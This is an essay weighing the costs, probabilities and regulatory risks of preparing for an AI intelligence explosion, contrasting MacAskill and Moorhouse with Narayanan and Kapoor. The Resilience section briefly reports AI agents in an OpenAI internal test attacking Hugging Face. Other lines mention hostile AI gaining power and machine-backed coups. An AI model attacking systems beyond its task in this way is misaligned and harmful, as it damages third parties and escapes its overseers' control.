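Between the third and fourth rows, the price falls from $100 million to $10 million. This lowers the break-even probability from 20 to 2 percent if the measure can do harm only during an explosion, but only from 60 to 51 percent if it can do harm whether or not one occurs. A cheap measure can therefore be a poor choice if it might damage a world in which nothing unusual happens.

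Insurance also covers a limited period, and so does much preparation. If someone gives an explosion a 60 percent chance, spread evenly from 2026 to 2100, the chance that it starts in any given ten years is only 8 percent. To that person, training that goes out of date after ten years would still be worth $100 million if it were certain to work, but not if it had a 10 percent chance of working. Someone who put half of the 60 percent before 2036 would buy it in both cases. MacAskill and Moorhouse's case for acting now therefore depends more on their claim that an explosion may well begin by 2035 than on their claim about the century.

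### What the proposals would cost

MacAskill and Moorhouse give one example, in a footnote, to support the claim that preparing costs little. In an if-then commitment, a company or government promises to act if a test reveals, say, a dangerous new ability. Until then, the promise costs little more than the tests. This is a good example, but most of their proposals do not work this way.

| Proposal | Main cost if no explosion comes | Use without an explosion | How it could backfire |
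|---|---|---|---|
| AI tools for checking facts, forecasting and policy advice | Development and testing | High | People trust wrong answers |
| AI access and training for civil servants | Secure systems and staff time | High | Sensitive data leaks |
| Experts in neglected fields | Salaries, and the other work they could have done | High for space law, low for molecular printers | They promote a mistaken theory |
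| Conditional limits on space resources | Diplomats' time | Some | The trigger is badly chosen |
| Research on digital minds | Salaries | Some | It encourages false beliefs about AI feelings |
| Legal rights for digital minds | Lawsuits and restrictions on developers | Low, unless some AI is sentient | Hostile AI gains power |
| Compulsory testing before release | Delays to useful products | High if the tests find real faults | Countries without tests gain an advantage |

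The measures for civil servants look worthwhile. MacAskill and Moorhouse say that officials in the United States and Britain who work on sensitive subjects cannot easily use the strongest models available to the public. Fixing this would help a government even if AI improved slowly. Governments would still have to do it carefully, because New York City's chatbot for businesses told them to break the law.

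The space proposals vary in the burden they would impose. An outright ban on using space resources would stop companies that have harmed nobody. MacAskill and Moorhouse also suggest rules that would take effect only once an intelligence explosion had begun, or once the space economy had reached 1 percent of the size of the Earth's. The second trigger needs more thought, because it could limit mining before anyone had mined anything. The Space Foundation, an American nonprofit, valued the space economy at $613 billion in 2024, already more than 0.5 percent of world output, and much of that came from services such as satellite navigation and television.

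Research on digital minds costs little, and MacAskill and Moorhouse think it is the most important work on the subject for now. The rules they suggest would cost more. One would require developers to give sentient AI systems the ability to refuse tasks for good reasons. Since nobody can tell which systems are sentient, a cautious regulator would have to apply the rule to many that feel nothing.

Of the proposed preparations, slowing the intelligence explosion is the least like cheap insurance. If a year's new models would raise American output by 1 percent, delaying them for a year would cost about $300 billion, or 3,000 times as much as the training programme in the example. A delay of a few weeks for testing would cost far less. MacAskill and Moorhouse also want to spread the supply chain for computer chips across democratic countries, which is expensive too. In 2022 the US Congress set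 aside $39 billion in subsidies for chip factories alone. But Congress did so for reasons of trade and national security, without assuming an intelligence explosion was coming.

Governments have good reasons to train officials and build better forecasting tools even without an intelligence explosion, so the insurance argument is only a reason to do so sooner. The argument matters most for measures that would pay off only if an explosion happens. Some of these are small commitments, such as research on digital minds and conditional agreements about space, but broad rights for AI systems and long delays to new models would be major ones.

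*AI Preparedness*, from the Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations, applies a similar test to European policy. It identifies twenty policies that perform well in all five of its scenarios, which include an arms race between the United States and China, a market dominated by a few companies, and international cooperation. A government can use this method without agreeing on how likely each scenario is. But a policy that does fairly well in all five may still be too weak for the worst of them, and twenty useful policies still compete for the same officials' time.

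### Probabilities nobody can check

Narayanan and Kapoor reject the calculation because they think nobody has a sound basis for the probability. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), they cite a 2022 tournament in which forecasters spent months trying to persuade one another. The median AI expert put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 3 percent, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38 percent. To break even, a $100 million programme that helped only against extinction would need a benefit of about $3.3 billion at the first figure and about $26 billion at the second.

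Some forecasters do look for comparable cases. In *AI Reference Classes*, Freitas-Groff (2023) found that the probability of extinction from AGI by 2070 ranged from one in 10,000 to one in six, depending on which cases were chosen and how they were interpreted. He thinks these estimates are enough to show that concern about AI does not rest on speculation alone. But the highest is about 1,700 times the lowest, so a government could justify a very small or a very large budget by choosing its comparison.

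People also can't identify the best forecasters of rare disasters from their track records. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who always know the true probability. One reports it exactly, while the other never gives a figure below 1 percent. To be 95 percent sure that the first would score higher, we would need about a hundred million forecasts under one common scoring method and about a trillion under another. The second forecaster could therefore report a one-in-a-million risk as 1 percent, ten thousand times too high, without anyone noticing.

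These are serious problems for anyone who justifies a policy by multiplying a tiny probability by an enormous benefit. They matter less for the training programme, because to use the rule a government only has to know whether the probability is above the programme's threshold of 1 percent. Even someone who gives an explosion in the next decade a 2 percent chance is above that. Narayanan and Kapoor also object that the benefits are as uncertain as the probabilities, and that nobody can be sure whether some policies would help or harm. In the table, a small change in the chance of backfiring can move the threshold a long way, which supports their objection.

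They also object on political principle, arguing that a liberal democracy should not restrict people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. This counts against banning a model's release because of a guess about extinction, but it is hardly a reason to stop a government from teaching its own staff to use AI.

### Restrictions based on anticipated harm

Narayanan and Kapoor developed this point in their Knight First Amendment Institute essay of May 2026, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* They were answering the journalist Derek Thompson, who agreed with them that AI was changing the economy slowly but thought its dangers justified extraordinary rules on what companies may sell. Narayanan and Kapoor call an intervention more extraordinary the more of these features it has:

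- It restricts an activity because of harm that people expect, before the harm has occurred.
- It restricts people who are not directly responsible for the harm, such as the makers of a tool that criminals might misuse.
- It avoids the normal democratic process, for example through an emergency declaration.

They do not rule out such measures, but they want stronger justification for them, especially when a less restrictive alternative exists.

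Their best historical example is encryption, which makes messages unreadable to outsiders. In the 1990s the US government feared that encryption would protect criminals. Officials restricted exports of encryption software, proposed that the government should always have a way to read private messages, and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released his software. Court rulings and executive action eventually removed these restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping. The officials were right that criminals would use it, but they failed to foresee how much everyone else would gain.

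Narayanan and Kapoor expect restrictions on AI models to keep growing, so they ask supporters of the restrictions to say in advance where they would stop. That is a fair request, but governments sometimes give up such powers, as the history of encryption shows.

Most of MacAskill and Moorhouse's proposals have none of the three features. Compulsory testing has the first two, though a legislature could pass it in the normal way, and Narayanan and Kapoor regard voluntary testing before release as fairly mild. Narayanan and Kapoor's criticism applies most directly to the proposal that the United States and its allies build a long lead in AI and then use it to slow down safely. Maintaining that lead would mean keeping the technology from rivals, which Narayanan and Kapoor think would require ever stricter controls. The proposal is also in tension with MacAskill and Moorhouse's worry about concentrated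 power, since they want many countries and companies to have access to the best AI.

### Rules written too early

An early rule can also preserve a mistaken idea of the technology. *Distinguishing Predictive and Generative AI in Regulation* (2025) describes how policymakers spent a decade designing their methods around predictive AI, which estimates things like whether a borrower will repay a loan. The European Commission proposed its AI Act in 2021 without rules for general-purpose models, and legislators had to add them after chatbots arrived.

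Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, gives two other examples. A law might class all AI in insurance as high-risk, although a program that reads scanned forms is much less dangerous than one that decides claims. A law that divides decisions only into "fully automated" and all others would discourage companies from inventing new kinds of human oversight.

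MacAskill and Moorhouse say that one reason to start now is that early rules can last a long time. They cite Section 230, a 1996 US law that protects websites from most liability for what their users post. Its drafters had online message boards in mind, but it now covers companies with billions of users. Americans still argue about whether it was a mistake. When a law lasts this long, its errors last along with its benefits. That is also a reason to be careful with early rules on digital minds, which people understand far less well than Congress understood message boards.

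Early rules sometimes work well. Narayanan and Kapoor say that a US law passed in 2000 helped online trade grow by making electronic signatures legally valid. That law removed an obstacle to something people already wanted to do, so its drafters did not have to predict much.

### Resilience

Narayanan and Kapoor's alternative is resilience, which the legal scholars Gary Marchant and Yvonne Stevens define as the capacity of a system to deal with harm. A resilient society acts beforehand to limit the damage, without needing to know exactly what will go wrong. When programs called worms began to spread across the internet, companies improved their software, tested it automatically and paid people who reported flaws. Governments did not restrict access to computers. Tools that find software flaws far faster than any human have been freely available for years, and defenders have used them to repair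 their own systems.

Narayanan and Kapoor would extend this work to schools, hospitals and power grids, which have weaker defences than technology companies. They also want early warning systems, protection for whistleblowers, more technical experts in government, and mandatory accident reporting. They call these "no regret" policies because they would help however AI develops. The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face supports their case. OpenAI was running the agents in an internal test, so a ban on releasing dangerous models would not have stopped the attack.

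The other half of their plan is to reduce uncertainty. They want governments to fund research, for example on how criminals really use AI, and to consider whether each policy would produce better evidence. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) explains that this can require some early regulation, because governments that demand strong evidence before they act may never get the information they need. A company has little reason to publish its accidents until a law requires it. The demand for evidence can also block action on present harms. *Pitfalls* cites a former adviser at Stanford University who said there was too little evidence of AI discrimination to justify a policy.

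Much of this overlaps with what MacAskill and Moorhouse call cross-cutting measures, which improve decisions on many subjects at once. Like Narayanan and Kapoor, they want officials who understand AI and institutions that can respond to surprises. MacAskill and Moorhouse say nobody in 1925 could have predicted the problems of the following century in detail. Narayanan and Kapoor similarly warn against "the false comfort of prediction" in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*.

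Narayanan and Kapoor disagree with AI Futures about how far to prepare for particular distant problems. Narayanan and Kapoor see no need to plan for a world beyond the gradual changes they expect, so they see little point in rules on interstellar probes or votes for digital minds. They also cautiously favour openly released models because these increase competition and give defenders better tools, though they admit that open release could make a superintelligence harder to control. AI Futures doubts that wider access would make governments more responsive. It suggests that a government could tighten sanctions on terrorists more easily with a few large banks than with thousands of cryptocurrencies. The comparison is a good argument against releasing every model, but it does not affect the case for defending hospitals or checking DNA orders.

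A more basic weakness of resilience is that people usually build it by learning from harm. The first major internet worm spread in 1988, and Microsoft did not make security its top priority until 2002. If attackers' technology improved ten times as fast, they would make the progress of those years in about 16 months. A hospital can restore its records after a cyberattack, but some harms leave no chance to learn. A country may not recover from a coup backed by obedient machines, and mirror bacteria that had spread through the soil would be hard to remove. Prevention is worth more than recovery for such harms, even if it means acting on weaker evidence.

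The cheap measures have support from both sides. In November 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor published an article in Asterisk with people who wrote *AI 2027*. *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* says that AI will be a normal technology until strong AGI exists. AI Futures also supports transparency rules, accident reporting and whistleblower protection. RAND adds a commercial reason, which is that AI's value to a country depends on how much of the benefit is left after accidents and misuse.

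Agreement on these measures has not been enough to get them adopted. In their May 2026 essay, Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that the US federal government had yet to take concrete action on transparency, auditing or legal protection for safety researchers. They blame a political system in which too many people can block a decision, and add that issuing an order to a few AI companies is much easier than setting up a programme that needs money from Congress and cooperation between agencies. Money is a small obstacle to these measures compared with the limited attention of lawmakers.
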